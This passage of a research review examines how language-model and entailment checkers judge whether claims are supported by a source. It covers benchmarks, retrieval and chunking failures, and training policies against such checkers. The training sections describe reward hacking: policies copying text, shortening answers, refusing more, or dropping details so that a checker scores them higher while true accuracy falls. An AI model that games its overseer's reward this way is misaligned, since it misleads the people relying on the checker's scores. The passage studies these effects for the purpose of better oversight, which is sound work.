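These scores are weak evidence of accuracy on ordinary summaries, because Bao and colleagues deliberately chose difficult ones. They ran five checkers, including GPT-4o, and kept articles for which the checkers disagreed on at least seven of the ten summaries. When five checkers split three to two on a summary, either three or two of them are right, so their average accuracy on that summary is 60% or 40%, however good they are in general.

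*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* compares the same checkers on FaithBench and on three datasets without this selection. With one prompt, GPT-4o averaged 82% balanced accuracy on the three datasets and 63% on FaithBench. The reasoning model o3-mini, at its high setting, dropped from 80% to 63%, even though it played no part in choosing the articles. So the summaries must be hard for checkers in general, not just for the five that disagreed about them.

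Human annotators also found these cases hard. In some batches, their independent judgments agreed no better than chance, and agreement rose only after they discussed the cases. When o3-mini also received the human annotations for the other nine summaries of the same article, its balanced accuracy rose to 84%. The annotations may have helped it identify which facts to check, how strictly the annotators defined support, or both.

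FaithBench does not establish whether judges err differently on copied and reworded claims, because Bao and colleagues didn't sort its summaries by word overlap. They do describe the summaries as very abstractive, and they built a search tool for the annotators because matching exact words was of limited use in finding the relevant passages.

The labels do help in examining the role of prior knowledge, because they separate out "benign" hallucinations, which are supported by world knowledge, common sense or reasoning but not by the article. Even with the annotated examples, the judge accepted 60% of the summaries whose worst problem was a benign hallucination, compared with 19% of those with unwanted hallucinations. It may have relied on its own knowledge, or it may have treated the "benign" label in the examples as a reason to accept a summary.

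### Judges in 2026

No published study appears to have broken down the errors of 2026's frontier judges by how much wording a claim shares with its source. The closest evidence comes from tests that don't measure this overlap or include the strongest models of late 2026.

Kumar and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on 1,100 claims from LLM-AggreFact, 100 from each of its 11 datasets. The judges' balanced accuracies were between 77.5% and 79.5% with the source and between 56.5% and 58.7% without it, so their verdicts depended heavily on the source and not just on what the models had learned in training.

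When given the source, the judges scored only slightly above the 77% that GPT-4 Turbo averaged in Godbole and Jia's tests, although the samples differ. Opus 4.8 costs 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini 2.5 Flash, yet all three judges scored within two points of one another, which is about the margin of error for a sample of this size. Either better models are little more accurate on these claims, or mistakes and ambiguities in the labels limit how high any judge can score.

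On LLM-AggreFact, Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected 15% of the supported claims when it had the source, and its balanced accuracy implies that it missed between 26% and 30% of the unsupported ones. On a set of news summaries, the same judge more often erred by rejecting correct text. It flagged 31% of the correct sentences and missed 16% of those with errors. Kumar and colleagues used the judge differently on the two datasets. For LLM-AggreFact, they took the majority of three verdicts. For the news summaries, they asked the judge to list defects and counted a defect if any of three attempts mentioned it, which makes false alarms more likely. Whether a judge looks too lenient or too strict therefore depends partly on how people use it.

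The news results also changed when the judge received a human-written reference summary along with the article. It flagged 70% of correct sentences instead of 31%. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the judge relied on the reference because comparing two short summaries is easier than finding the relevant passage in an article. It could then flag a correct sentence for covering something that the reference leaves out.

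Kumar and colleagues also built a checker from a small entailment model. It links each claim to its evidence and looks for patterns of missing support. On answers from RAGTruth, a set of model responses with human-marked errors, the checker found 93% of the errors, compared with Gemini's 92%, and raised a quarter fewer false alarms. On 200 pairs of correct and hallucinated summaries, it flagged 96% of the hallucinated ones but also 92% of the correct ones. The researchers conclude that the checker treats paraphrase as unsupported.

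Gemini reached a balanced accuracy of 70% on the same summarization task, compared with 52% for the entailment checker. But Gemini scored 69% without seeing the documents, so it must have found most of the hallucinated summaries from their content or style. Its lead over the checker therefore doesn't show that it was better at comparing reworded summaries with their sources.

A legal benchmark shows more clearly how newer judges handle small changes. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, tested seven models on 3,396 short claims about decisions of New York's highest court. Each model received the full decision and labeled the claim as supported, refuted or not found. A language model generated the claims, with instructions to keep the false ones to the decision's topic and vocabulary. The table shows how often the models chose the correct label for each kind of false claim.

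| Change to the claim | Lowest model (%) | Median model (%) | Highest model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swaps a name for another from the same decision | 80 | 94 | 98 |
| Reverses the outcome | 91 | 97 | 99 |
| Changes a condition | 93 | 98 | 100 |
| Confuses the majority with the dissent | 77 | 88 | 98 |
| Cites a case that the decision never mentions | 24 | 80 | 95 |
| Adds a plausible procedural detail | 45 | 90 | 97 |
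| Mentions an argument that the court never discussed | 66 | 84 | 93 |

Name swaps and reversals, like the role swap in the budget example, mostly reuse the decision's language, and most of the models identified nearly all of them. They did worse on invented citations, even though any checker that looks for words missing from the source would easily flag an invented case name. BERT seemed to use such mismatches to reject entailment. The newer models' errors don't fit that kind of word matching well, and these models seem to have more trouble with plausible additions than with rearranged facts.

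The seven models judged supported claims correctly 98% of the time, although these claims restated the decisions instead of quoting them. By comparison, GPT-4 Turbo had rejected 28% of the supported XSum summaries. But the legal claims may have been much easier, since a language model wrote them directly from the decisions and people didn't label them one by one. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest overall accuracy, 97%, but it was also used to build the dataset, so the claims may have suited it.

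The models differed most in how often they accepted claims that the decision neither supported nor contradicted. Gemini 3 Flash labeled 4% of these claims as supported, GLM-4.7 10% and Llama 3.3 70B 49%. Demir and Canbaz examined 27 claims that at least six of the seven models got wrong and found that models often relied on their legal knowledge instead of the decision's text.

In one of these cases, the claim described an appeal from a conviction for "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident", but the decision gave only the number of the traffic law that the defendant had violated. Models often labeled the claim as supported, presumably because they had learned in training what that law covers. Demir and Canbaz count this as an error because the decision doesn't contain the description. A lawyer might instead see the claim as a correct paraphrase of the statute number, in which case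 a checker that required the same words would raise a false alarm.

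## Can overseers verify conclusions that the source implies but does not state?

The 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck rejects the claim that water boils at 100°C when the source gives the boiling point as 212°F. Delip Rao and Chris Callison-Burch use this example in *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* to argue that leading checkers match text when they should reason. Their checker, ClaimTrace, accepts the claim. It has only 1 billion parameters, but it writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

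ClaimTrace first wrongly equates 100C with 100F, then correctly converts 100C to 212F. The example doesn't show why each checker answered as it did. MiniCheck returns a verdict without an explanation, so it may have searched for "100C" and not found it, or it may have failed to convert the units. ClaimTrace may have accepted the claim because water's boiling point is common knowledge. A fairer test would use an unfamiliar liquid that boils at 194F, with a correct claim that it boils at 90C and a false claim that it boils at 95C.

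Larger tests suggest that big general models can verify many unstated conclusions and that small trained checkers are worse at it. Both also reject correct conclusions for reasons that have little to do with how well they reason. They often see only part of the source, and they may require stronger support than the people who labeled the claims did.

### How much inference do benchmarks require?

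Rao and Callison-Burch had GPT-4o-mini explain its verdicts on 30,400 claims from LLM-AggreFact, then sorted the explanations by type of reasoning. In most cases, GPT-4o-mini had only found a passage that matched the claim. Step-by-step checking was rare, at about 0.9% of claims even in the dataset where it was most frequent. Combining several pieces of information was common in one dataset, the CNN/DM summaries, where about half of the claims needed it. But each claim there is a whole summary, so a checker may have to combine evidence even if every sentence is copied from the source.

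These categories don't cleanly separate matching from inference. Finding a matching passage includes finding a paraphrase, which takes more than comparing words. And the paper's example of step-by-step checking is a line from a recipe whose ingredients all appear in the source.

A bigger limitation is that Rao and Callison-Burch kept only the 24,100 claims on which GPT-4o-mini agreed with the human label. They discarded 6,300 claims, about a fifth of the total, which probably include many of the hardest ones. If all of these required inference, such claims would be far more common in the benchmark than the published breakdown suggests, though some probably just have wrong labels.

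The researchers also trained ClaimTrace on the explanations they kept and examined its errors on three sets of claims.

| Claims | Most common error | Second most common error |
|---|---|---|
| LLM-AggreFact | Accepting a claim that resembles the source (5.3% of all claims) | Failing to combine several sentences (4.6% of all claims) |
| Scientific claims | Demanding explicit evidence for every detail (41.4% of errors) | Confusing negation or the order of events (32.8% of errors) |
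| Math word problems | Getting the arithmetic wrong (43.2% of errors) | Demanding explicit evidence for every detail (25.0% of errors) |

ClaimTrace's most common mistake on LLM-AggreFact is missing an error, while its most common mistake on scientific claims is raising a false alarm. So the same checker can look too lenient on one kind of text and too strict on another. In one false alarm, ClaimTrace rejected a claim about the 1,000 Genomes Project because the document didn't mention the number of genomes. In another, the document contained enough information to work out that Janet makes $18 a day at a market, but ClaimTrace got the calculation wrong.

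The researchers call the most common LLM-AggreFact error "lexical overlap bias". The label describes what the accepted claims look like, but it doesn't prove that the shared words caused ClaimTrace to accept them. ClaimTrace is also a very small model, so its error rates are weak evidence about larger judges. On math problems, both ClaimTrace and a specialized 7-billion-parameter checker did little better than guessing.

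### Small checkers and claims that join several facts

*Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared MiniCheck with 12 general language models on claims from 14 datasets. Eleven make up LLM-AggreFact, and a twelfth, SciFact, contains scientific claims. The other two require more reasoning. Hover's claims combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, and CoverBench's involve material such as financial tables and structured data.

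The researchers removed claims that nearly copied the source, corrected wrong labels and set aside ambiguous claims. The table gives macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims. The general models' prompts included nine worked examples.

| Checker | LLM-AggreFact | SciFact | Hover | CoverBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 85.4 | 93.2 | 85.3 | 75.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 83.7 | 89.8 | 81.6 | 74.0 |
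| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 81.0 | 93.2 | 79.0 | 71.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 79.3 | 92.2 | 78.3 | 68.5 |
| MiniCheck, 7 billion | 82.0 | 89.8 | 74.9 | 59.3 |

On LLM-AggreFact, MiniCheck beat two much larger models and came within 3.4 points of o1. But it trailed o1 by 10.4 points on Hover and 15.8 on CoverBench. A company that chose its checker by LLM-AggreFact score would miss most of this gap.

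Hover is better evidence about inference than CoverBench because its sources are ordinary prose. MiniCheck's low score on CoverBench may come partly from unfamiliar formats. The general models also had an advantage, since some of their worked examples showed how to join several facts. Small size doesn't fully explain the gap, because Seo and colleagues narrowed it by training a model of similar size on claims of this kind.

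These scores don't show whether MiniCheck rejected valid conclusions or accepted invalid ones, because macro F1 combines both errors. A checker that relied on word overlap could make either error.

### Checking reviewers' claims against a paper

Peer reviewers often make claims about a paper that it neither states nor directly denies. *Peerify* (Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for checking such claims. The system searches the reviewed paper for relevant passages, and a language model uses them to label the claim "supported", "partially supported", "not supported" or "not determined".

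The researchers tested five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, with four search methods. One test set has 500 claims from the papers, all of which should count as supported. The other has 800 claims from reviews, which the researchers labeled twice, once based on the discussion between authors and reviewers and once based on the paper. People also labeled 300 of these claims by hand. The last column shows the accuracy of always choosing the most common label.

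| Claims | Accuracy across models and search methods (%) | Always choosing the most common label (%) |
|---|---|---|
| From the paper | 74–90 | 100 |
| From reviews, labels from the discussion | 23–32 | 39 |
| From reviews, labels from the paper | 21–51 | 45 |
| From reviews, labels by hand | 23–34 | 36 |

Every claim in the first set is supported, so that set can only reveal false alarms. The researchers inspected 150 of the errors, 30 from each model. In 83 of them, the model had the right passage but didn't label the claim supported because the passage didn't repeat some detail, such as an exact count or a reference to an appendix. In 54, the search missed the supporting passage. The other 13 were answers the system couldn't read.

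Some of the 83 verdicts may be reasonable. If the retrieved passages lacked an exact count, "partially supported" was arguably the right label for those passages, even if the count appeared elsewhere in the paper. Either way, these errors involve missing details rather than long chains of reasoning.

Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues attribute the much lower accuracy on reviewers' claims to both difficult inference and ambiguous claims. Poor search is not the main cause, because even when the models were given the whole paper, the best one reached only 44% on the labels from the paper, and none exceeded 38% on the labels assigned by hand.

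The two sets of labels point to a problem with the test itself. The same two language models produced both sets, with a person settling disagreements, but the sets match on only 175 of the 800 claims. Unrelated sets with the same proportions of each label would match on about 163 by chance. An author may concede a point that the paper doesn't settle, or dispute one that the paper seems to confirm. A checker that reads only the paper can't predict labels that depend on the author's reply, however well it reasons.

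On the 175 claims with matching labels, the best accuracy was 54%, compared with 34% for always answering "supported". But most of the matches could be coincidental, so these claims may be almost as ambiguous as the rest. The results on reviewers' claims therefore can't show how well models verify inferences.

Standard entailment models did even worse, with a macro F1 of at most 0.24 on any version of the test. The best language models reached 0.45 to 0.50 on the versions that can be settled from the paper itself. The entailment models did worse partly because they had no label for partial support and could read only 512 tokens, which cut off most of the retrieved text.

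### When the checker sees only part of the source

Splitting or searching a long source can decide the verdict before the checker has compared the claim with the right evidence. For a source d split into K chunks, Godbole and Jia write the usual rule as

A(d, c) = max over k from 1 to K of A(d⁽ᵏ⁾, c)

where d⁽ᵏ⁾ is the k-th chunk. The system accepts the claim if any single chunk supports it.

Suppose a council approved its budget on March 3 and a library closed on March 5. A long council report gives the first date on page 3 and the second on page 48. The claim to check is "The library closed two days after the council approved the budget." A reader of the whole report would accept it. But the chunk with page 3 doesn't mention the library, and the chunk with page 48 doesn't mention the budget vote. A good checker might score the claim at 0.04 against one chunk and 0.06 against the other.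 The system takes the higher score, 0.06, and rejects the claim, even though the checker judged each chunk correctly.

Taking the maximum could also cause missed errors, because each chunk is another chance to accept an unsupported claim. If a checker had an independent 1% chance of accepting an unsupported claim on each chunk, it would accept 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, of such claims after reading 20 chunks. Godbole and Jia found the opposite when they ran Bespoke-MiniCheck on both whole documents and 500-token chunks. With chunks, it accepted fewer supported claims and rejected more unsupported ones, and accepted claims about 6% less often overall.

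They also looked for claims that draw on several chunks. Their measure compares the claim's overlap with the whole document to its highest overlap with any one chunk:

R2-diff = ROUGE-2 precision(d, c) − max over k of ROUGE-2 precision(d⁽ᵏ⁾, c)

If a claim has ten word pairs, and seven appear in the document but at most four appear in any one chunk, R2-diff is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. For claims with a positive R2-diff, splitting the document changed the verdict from supported to unsupported in more than 10% of cases on eight of 11 datasets. Changes in the other direction stayed below 5%.

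This is strong evidence that splitting causes rejections, because the checker, the claim and the document all stayed the same. However, R2-diff is a rough measure of whether a claim depends on several chunks. It can be positive because a common pair such as "of the" happens to occur in another chunk, and it can be zero when a claim joins distant passages in entirely new words. The effect on claims that do depend on several chunks is therefore probably larger than these figures suggest.

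Searching has a similar weakness. In their tests on long documents, Mujahid and colleagues found the source sentences most similar to each summary sentence s, added the w sentences on either side of each one, and took the best score:

score(s) = max over k of M(s, passage k with w neighbors on each side)

M is the metric, such as MiniCheck. The table shows MiniCheck's average score for the unedited texts by how much of the source it received.

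| What MiniCheck received | Legal summaries | Computer science answers |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved sentences only | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| One neighbor on each side | 0.53 | 0.15 |
| Two neighbors on each side | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| The whole source | 0.84 | 0.32 |

On legal text, using the whole source instead of single sentences raised the average score by 0.37, while paraphrasing the same summaries had changed it by only 0.01. AlignScore also rose on legal text, from 0.36 with no neighboring sentences to 0.64 with two on each side. The two versions of SummaC hardly changed, probably because they compare one sentence with another and can't make much use of longer passages. People didn't label whether these texts were supported, so a higher score isn't always more accurate, but many of the low scores are probably false alarms.

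Mujahid and colleagues also measured each summary sentence's average similarity to all the sentences in the source. A sentence that resembles much of the source tends to be a general statement whose evidence is scattered. On legal text and fiction, such sentences got lower scores, and the drop was steepest for AlignScore and BARTScore. On computer science, many metrics gave them higher scores, perhaps because several papers repeated the same point. The lower scores could also reflect real errors, since general statements may be wrong more often and the experiment had no human labels to check this.

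Searches have particular trouble with conclusions that need several facts. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, 2026) searched 609 news articles for the evidence behind 2,255 questions, each needing two to four facts. The top ten passages contained at least one of the facts for 82% of questions but all of them for only 19%. Arithmetic can explain most of this difference. If a search independently finds each of three facts half the time, it finds at least one in 87.5% of cases and all three in 12.5%.

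Missing evidence may also make models decline questions they could otherwise answer. In a second test, Banerjee and colleagues asked questions about one of 11 scientific papers. Five frontier models declined 24% to 40% of the answerable questions when given only three retrieved paragraphs, and 13% to 18% when given all 11 papers. Retrieval did better on most of the unanswerable questions, where declining was correct, so the overall scores looked similar. The test had only 50 questions, but a checker with a poor search could likewise reject more supported claims while appearing better at catching unsupported ones.

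Some searches count matching words, while others compare numerical representations of meaning. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) used word matching to retrieve passages in a test that scatters facts through long documents. All three models scored higher with the full text than with the retrieved passages, although the margins of error overlap. In *Peerify*, neither word matching nor meaning-based search was consistently better, so switching methods may not solve the problem.

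### Evidence that shares no words with the question

A model that receives the whole source still has to find the relevant part. Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues (2025) tested in *NoLiMa* whether models depend on shared words to do this. They hid one sentence in a long text and asked a question that had almost no words in common with it. For example, the hidden sentence might be that Stuart has been vegan for years, and the question might be which character can't eat brandade, a fish dish. An overseer checking the claim "Stuart can't eat brandade" against a long record faces much the same task.

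Most models could answer such questions in short texts, so they had the necessary knowledge, but they often failed in longer texts. At 32,000 tokens (roughly 24,000 words), 11 of 13 models fell below half their short-text scores. The table includes later results from Adobe Research's *NoLiMa* repository and from *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (Pal, Hovsepian and colleagues, 2025), which tested Claude models.

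| Model | Short texts (%) | 32,000 tokens (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 97.0 | 79.8 | Adobe Research |
| GPT-4o | 99.3 | 69.7 | Modarressi and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, without reasoning | 94.4 | 48.4 | Adobe Research |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 94.7 | 45.6 | Pal and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 76.7 | 14.2 | Adobe Research |

Reasoning helped but didn't remove the problem. On the ten hardest question-and-sentence pairs, OpenAI's o3 scored 100% on short texts but 58.5% at 32,000 tokens. GPT-4o, which doesn't reason before answering, fell from 99.9% to 38.5%.

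Long texts make most tasks harder, so these declines don't by themselves prove that missing word overlap caused them. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that between 4,000 and 32,000 tokens, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B fell from 36.7% to 17.2% on *NoLiMa*, but only from 86.4% to 77.0% on another question-answering test. *NoLiMa* also requires background knowledge, so overlap isn't the only difference between the tests. Still, the contrast suggests that models find it especially hard to locate evidence that doesn't share words with the question.

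Pal and colleagues tried to replace the missing cue by adding labels to the text for the kinds of things it mentioned. This raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy at 32,000 tokens from 45.6% to 52.4%. Most of the loss remained, even though the labels came from the benchmark's own keyword list, which a real overseer wouldn't have.

Banerjee and colleagues extended the test to texts of up to a million characters and required models to cite the lines they used. They also hid two sentences in another version, one about the character and one giving the background fact that links the character to the question. The table shows how often models cited each sentence.

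| Model | Sentence about the character (%) | Background fact (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.5 | 99.8 |
| GPT-5 | 95.1 | 98.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 78.5 | 85.2 |
| GPT-4o | 71.3 | 20.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.6 | 21.4 |

Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 found nearly all of the evidence, so not all current models have the weakness that *NoLiMa* exposed. Claude Sonnet 4.5's figure for the background fact may be low because the model had already learned what brandade contains and didn't need to look it up, rather than because it overlooked the sentence.

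A further test replaced the background fact with one that contradicts common knowledge. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash still mostly answered according to the text, while GPT-4o and the Claude Sonnet models did noticeably worse. A judge that fills gaps from memory may therefore verify an ordinary conclusion correctly but fail when the source describes something unusual.

Even if the final model reads well, the search can miss the evidence. Banerjee and colleagues' search had to return 920 lines, more than a fifth of the text, to retrieve both hidden sentences from a million characters. It compared meanings rather than words, but a sentence about being vegan still didn't look very similar to a question about brandade.

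### How much should a checker be allowed to infer?

Whether a checker is wrong to reject an unstated conclusion depends on what "supported" means. Some conclusions follow from the source alone, some follow only with outside knowledge, and others are merely likely.

| What the claim needs | Source | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic on stated facts | The council voted seven to two. | The margin was five. |
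| Background knowledge | Water boils at 212F. | Water boils at 100C. |
| A likely interpretation | A diner praised shrimp "you could really sink your teeth into". | Reviewers praised the restaurant's fresh ingredients. |

The vote count entails the margin, but inferring the boiling point also requires knowing how to convert the units. The claim about ingredients might be false even if the review is accurate, because firm shrimp could have been frozen. That claim comes from LLM-AggreFact, where its label is "supported".

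The boiling-point claim could count as ambiguous under Seo and colleagues' definitions, which include a category for claims that depend on knowledge missing from the document, such as that H₂O is water. They found 159 ambiguous claims in a sample of 1,749. The ambiguity came from incomplete or indirect context in about 38% of these, unclear language in 30%, reliance on outside knowledge in 20% and numerical precision in 10%, such as whether "1000.3" can be written as "1000".

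Checkers disagree more about conclusions that the source implies but does not state. Seo and colleagues found that o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict on 85.3% of the clear claims but on only 69.2% of the ambiguous ones. The gap is partly due to how the claims were selected, because the researchers looked for ambiguity only in claims where at least one of four other models had disagreed with the original label.

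A strict standard lets a person trace every accepted claim to the source. It also prevents a checker from approving a claim because of a mistaken belief, or because the claim is true even though the source doesn't establish it. But it rejects useful work. People often ask a model to analyze a document because they want conclusions that the document doesn't spell out, and a checker that rejects all of them can't help tell good analysis from bad.

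A lenient standard avoids that problem but needs a limit on what background knowledge the checker may use. Unit conversions are the same everywhere, but "the Red Devils" refers to Manchester United only in some contexts. In one of Seo and colleagues' examples, a model treated the two names as equivalent and accepted a summary that the annotators had labeled unsupported. Someone who follows football would probably accept the summary too.

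A checker that is stricter than the human labelers can also appear to rely on word overlap. Suppose people label 100 copied and 100 reworded claims as supported, and 2 of the copied and 28 of the reworded ones depend on an unstated step. A checker that reads perfectly but rejects every unstated step will raise false alarms on 2% of the copied claims and 28% of the reworded ones. GPT-4 Turbo had the same false-alarm rates on CNN/DM and XSum, respectively. Such rates can therefore arise without a bias toward shared words, though the match doesn't show that strictness caused GPT-4 Turbo's errors.

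Conversely, if annotators are stricter than the checker, it will seem to miss errors when it accepts claims that they rejected. Seo and colleagues' corrections suggest that this affects the CNN/DM labels. After they corrected the labels and removed ambiguous cases, their sample went from 47 supported and 47 unsupported summaries to 62 supported and 21 unsupported. On XSum, the number of supported summaries fell from 50 to 42, and the number of unsupported ones barely changed. With these changes, checkers would seem to miss fewer errors on the copied CNN/DM summaries and raise fewer false alarms on the reworded XSum ones.

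These samples are small, and the researchers reviewed only labels that models had disputed with convincing reasons, so the corrections would tend to favor the models. Wrong labels also can't explain all the errors GPT-4 Turbo missed on CNN/DM.

Two versions of the budget claim could help distinguish a checker that rejects unstated conclusions from one that relies on shared words. Verifying "The council approved the budget by five votes" requires subtraction, although the claim has a coverage of 0.88. "Councillors passed the spending plan by seven votes to two" requires no subtraction and has a coverage of 0.60. The first kind of checker should reject the five-vote claim and accept the other, while the second kind should score the five-vote claim higher. The prompt for a test built from many such pairs would also need to state whether inferences count as support.

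## What does a model learn when it is trained against such an overseer?

A model trained against an overseer may copy more from the source, while training for other goals can move its wording away from the source. Both effects appear in results on TL;DR, a collection of Reddit posts with short summaries. In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) compared an ordinary summarizer with one rewarded by an entailment model and one that other researchers had trained on human preferences.

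| Training | Coverage (%) | Density | Length (tokens) | Accepted by the entailment model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example summaries only | 91.4 | 3.86 | 27.7 | 94.1 |
| Entailment reward | 92.9 | 4.14 | 26.6 | 99.4 |
| Human preferences | 89.2 | 3.56 | 37.1 | 94.6 |

The differences are small, and the reward may not explain all of them because the preference-trained summarizer was a different model. Human preferences can also lead to copying. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), policies trained only on people's comparisons of summaries copied whole sentences 71% of the time on TL;DR and 98% on CNN/DM. Policies that first learned from example summaries did so 6% and 30% of the time, but raters preferred the copying policies in 80% and 74% of comparisons.

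### How the weight on overlap changes the winner

Suppose a checker computes

score = (1 − w) × support + w × overlap

where support is 1 or 0, overlap is coverage, and w is the weight on overlap. During training, a policy writes several candidates, and each update makes the best-scoring one more likely. Here are the scores for the four budget claims, whose source says that the council approved the budget by seven votes to two after Mayor Ortiz withdrew her objection.

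| Candidate | Support | Overlap | w = 0 | w = 0.25 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The council approved the budget by seven votes to two. | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mayor Ortiz approved the budget after the council withdrew its objection. | 0 | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| Councillors passed the spending plan by a margin of five. | 1 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
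| Councillors passed the spending plan by a margin of three. | 0 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

If the overseer gives no weight to overlap, the copy and the version with the margin of five score the same. With any positive weight, the copy scores higher, and over many updates even a small advantage can train the model to copy habitually.

If the developer forbids exact copies, the margin of five scores highest until w reaches about 0.585. Above that, the role swap scores highest, so training makes a false claim more likely.

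Rewarding new wording carries the opposite risk. Dreyer and colleagues proposed a score for comparing summarizers that gives factuality twice the weight of abstractiveness:

score = (2 × factuality + abstractiveness) / 3

On CNN/DM, the most extractive summaries were 94.8% factual and 9.7% abstractive, for a combined score of 66.5 when factuality counts twice as much as abstractiveness. The most abstractive summaries were 76.7% factual and 70.8% abstractive, and scored 74.7. A policy trained on this score could therefore gain by writing more abstractively, even if it made more errors.

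### Why an accurate checker can also encourage copying

Copying can raise the reward even if the checker ignores overlap, because policies make more mistakes in sentences they write themselves. *Copying Is Not Grounding* expresses the usual reward, the share of supported sentences, as

R = s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a)

where ρ is the share of sentences that the policy copies, s_c is the share of copied sentences that are supported, and s_a is the same share for sentences it writes itself. In one set of model answers, people found 1.9% of copied sentences and 12.2% of self-written ones unsupported. At those rates, a checker that always agreed with people would give an average reward of 0.878 for no copying, 0.93 for half and 0.981 for all. An increase in copying after training is therefore not evidence that the checker counts shared words. A checker that did count them would widen the gap.

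The researchers trained the model Qwen3.5-9B to answer questions from retrieved passages, with a MiniCheck model as the checker. They mainly used GRPO, which samples several answers to a question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They also tried adding a penalty for moving away from the original model (a KL penalty) or for copying. In addition, they tried DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. In the table, an empty sentence is one the checker would accept from the question alone. Exact match measures how many of the expected short answers appear in the response.

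| Training | Length (words) | Copied words (%) | Refusals (%) | Empty sentences (%) | Exact match (%) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5 | 38.8 | 6.1 | 21.5 | 45.5 | 87.1 |
| GRPO | 13.7 | 72.8 | 0.0 | 18.1 | 27.6 | 98.9 |
| GRPO, KL penalty | 60.0 | 39.2 | 14.7 | 28.5 | 41.8 | 92.3 |
| GRPO, copying penalty | 36.9 | 11.8 | 64.5 | 67.4 | 20.2 | 92.0 |
| DPO | 55.7 | 53.4 | 1.7 | 16.9 | 41.8 | 94.6 |
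| DPO, pairs with similar copying | 59.7 | 44.9 | 6.1 | 21.5 | 43.8 | 90.4 |

Every method raised the reward and lowered exact match. Plain GRPO produced short answers that were mostly copied. With the KL penalty, copying stayed near its original level, but refusals more than doubled. With the copying penalty, the policy refused to answer nearly two-thirds of the questions.

The researchers' own method avoids these outcomes by giving a sentence credit only if the passages support it, the policy didn't copy it and it isn't empty. Training also compares individual sentences instead of whole answers, so a copied sentence can't benefit from appearing next to a good one. Across four models and five sets of questions, the median result was a 38% lower error rate in self-written sentences and 46% more supported ones. For one of the models, human annotators found 24.8% of sentences unsupported, compared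 with 33.2% before training. However, the copying test detects only matching runs of at least five words, so a close paraphrase still earns credit.

### When an entailment reward improves summaries

Roit and colleagues' results on XSum are the best evidence here that a reward from an entailment model can make summaries more faithful without much copying. Their main policy had 11 billion parameters and had already learned to summarize from examples. Its reward was

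(1 − α) × log P(entailed) + α × log(P_start / P_policy)

The first term rises with the entailment model's confidence that the article entails the summary. The second penalizes wording that is much more likely under the policy than under the starting model, so a larger α keeps the policy closer to the starting model. People then rated 100 summaries from each version.

| Measure | Before | After, α = 0.2 | After, α = 0.1 |
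|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the entailment model (%) | 63.9 | 83.2 | 94.7 |
| Supported, according to people (%) | 27.3 | 39.0 | 56.6 |
| Salient, according to people (%) | 61.6 | 70.6 | 78.0 |
| Coverage (%) | 68.9 | 72.1 | 75.0 |
| Density | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Length (tokens) | 21.7 | 20.1 | 17.7 |

With α = 0.1, the share of "supported" ratings more than doubled. Density stayed below 1, so the policy wasn't copying long passages. Coverage rose by six points, but removing invented names and numbers would also raise it, since those words often don't occur in the article.

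Some of the improvement came from leaving out details. The researchers inspected 60 cases in which the entailment model's verdict on a summary changed during training, usually from rejection to acceptance. In 27 of them, the policy had dropped a detail, and in 13 it had replaced one with something broader, such as saying that astronauts returned "to Earth" instead of saying that they landed in Florida. A much smaller, 220-million-parameter policy shortened its summaries to half the length of the human-written ones.

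The reward overstated the result, since the entailment model's score was 94.7% and the human raters' was 56.6%. Most raters rejected 39 of the 100 summaries from the α = 0.1 version, and 28 of those contained a small invention such as a name, number or job title. One summary called Kevin O'Malley the Irish ambassador, although the article didn't give his job. The entailment model accepted most of these additions, perhaps because it relied on facts from its training. Word overlap doesn't explain these errors well, since the additions weren't in the article.

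### Do the gains exceed what copying would give?

A method may make summaries more faithful only by making them copy more. To account for this, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Faithful or Extractive?*, divided training examples into four groups by coverage and fine-tuned BART on each group. None of the four models included a technique for improving faithfulness, so comparing them shows how faithfulness changes with copying alone.

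On Gigaword, where the task is to write a headline from an article's first sentence, the four models had coverages of 50%, 61%, 74% and 87%. People judged 72%, 80%, 87% and 89% of their headlines faithful, respectively. The next table compares other systems' faithfulness with the level expected at the same coverage, estimated by linear interpolation between the four models.

| System | Coverage (%) | Judged faithful (%) | Expected at that coverage (%) | Difference |
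|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, all training data | 76.1 | 83.3 | 87.1 | −3.8 |
| Loss Truncation | 79.6 | 87.2 | 87.8 | −0.6 |
| Training on words that DAE accepts | 78.2 | 86.3 | 87.5 | −1.2 |
| Selector | 64.6 | 84.2 | 81.7 | +2.5 |

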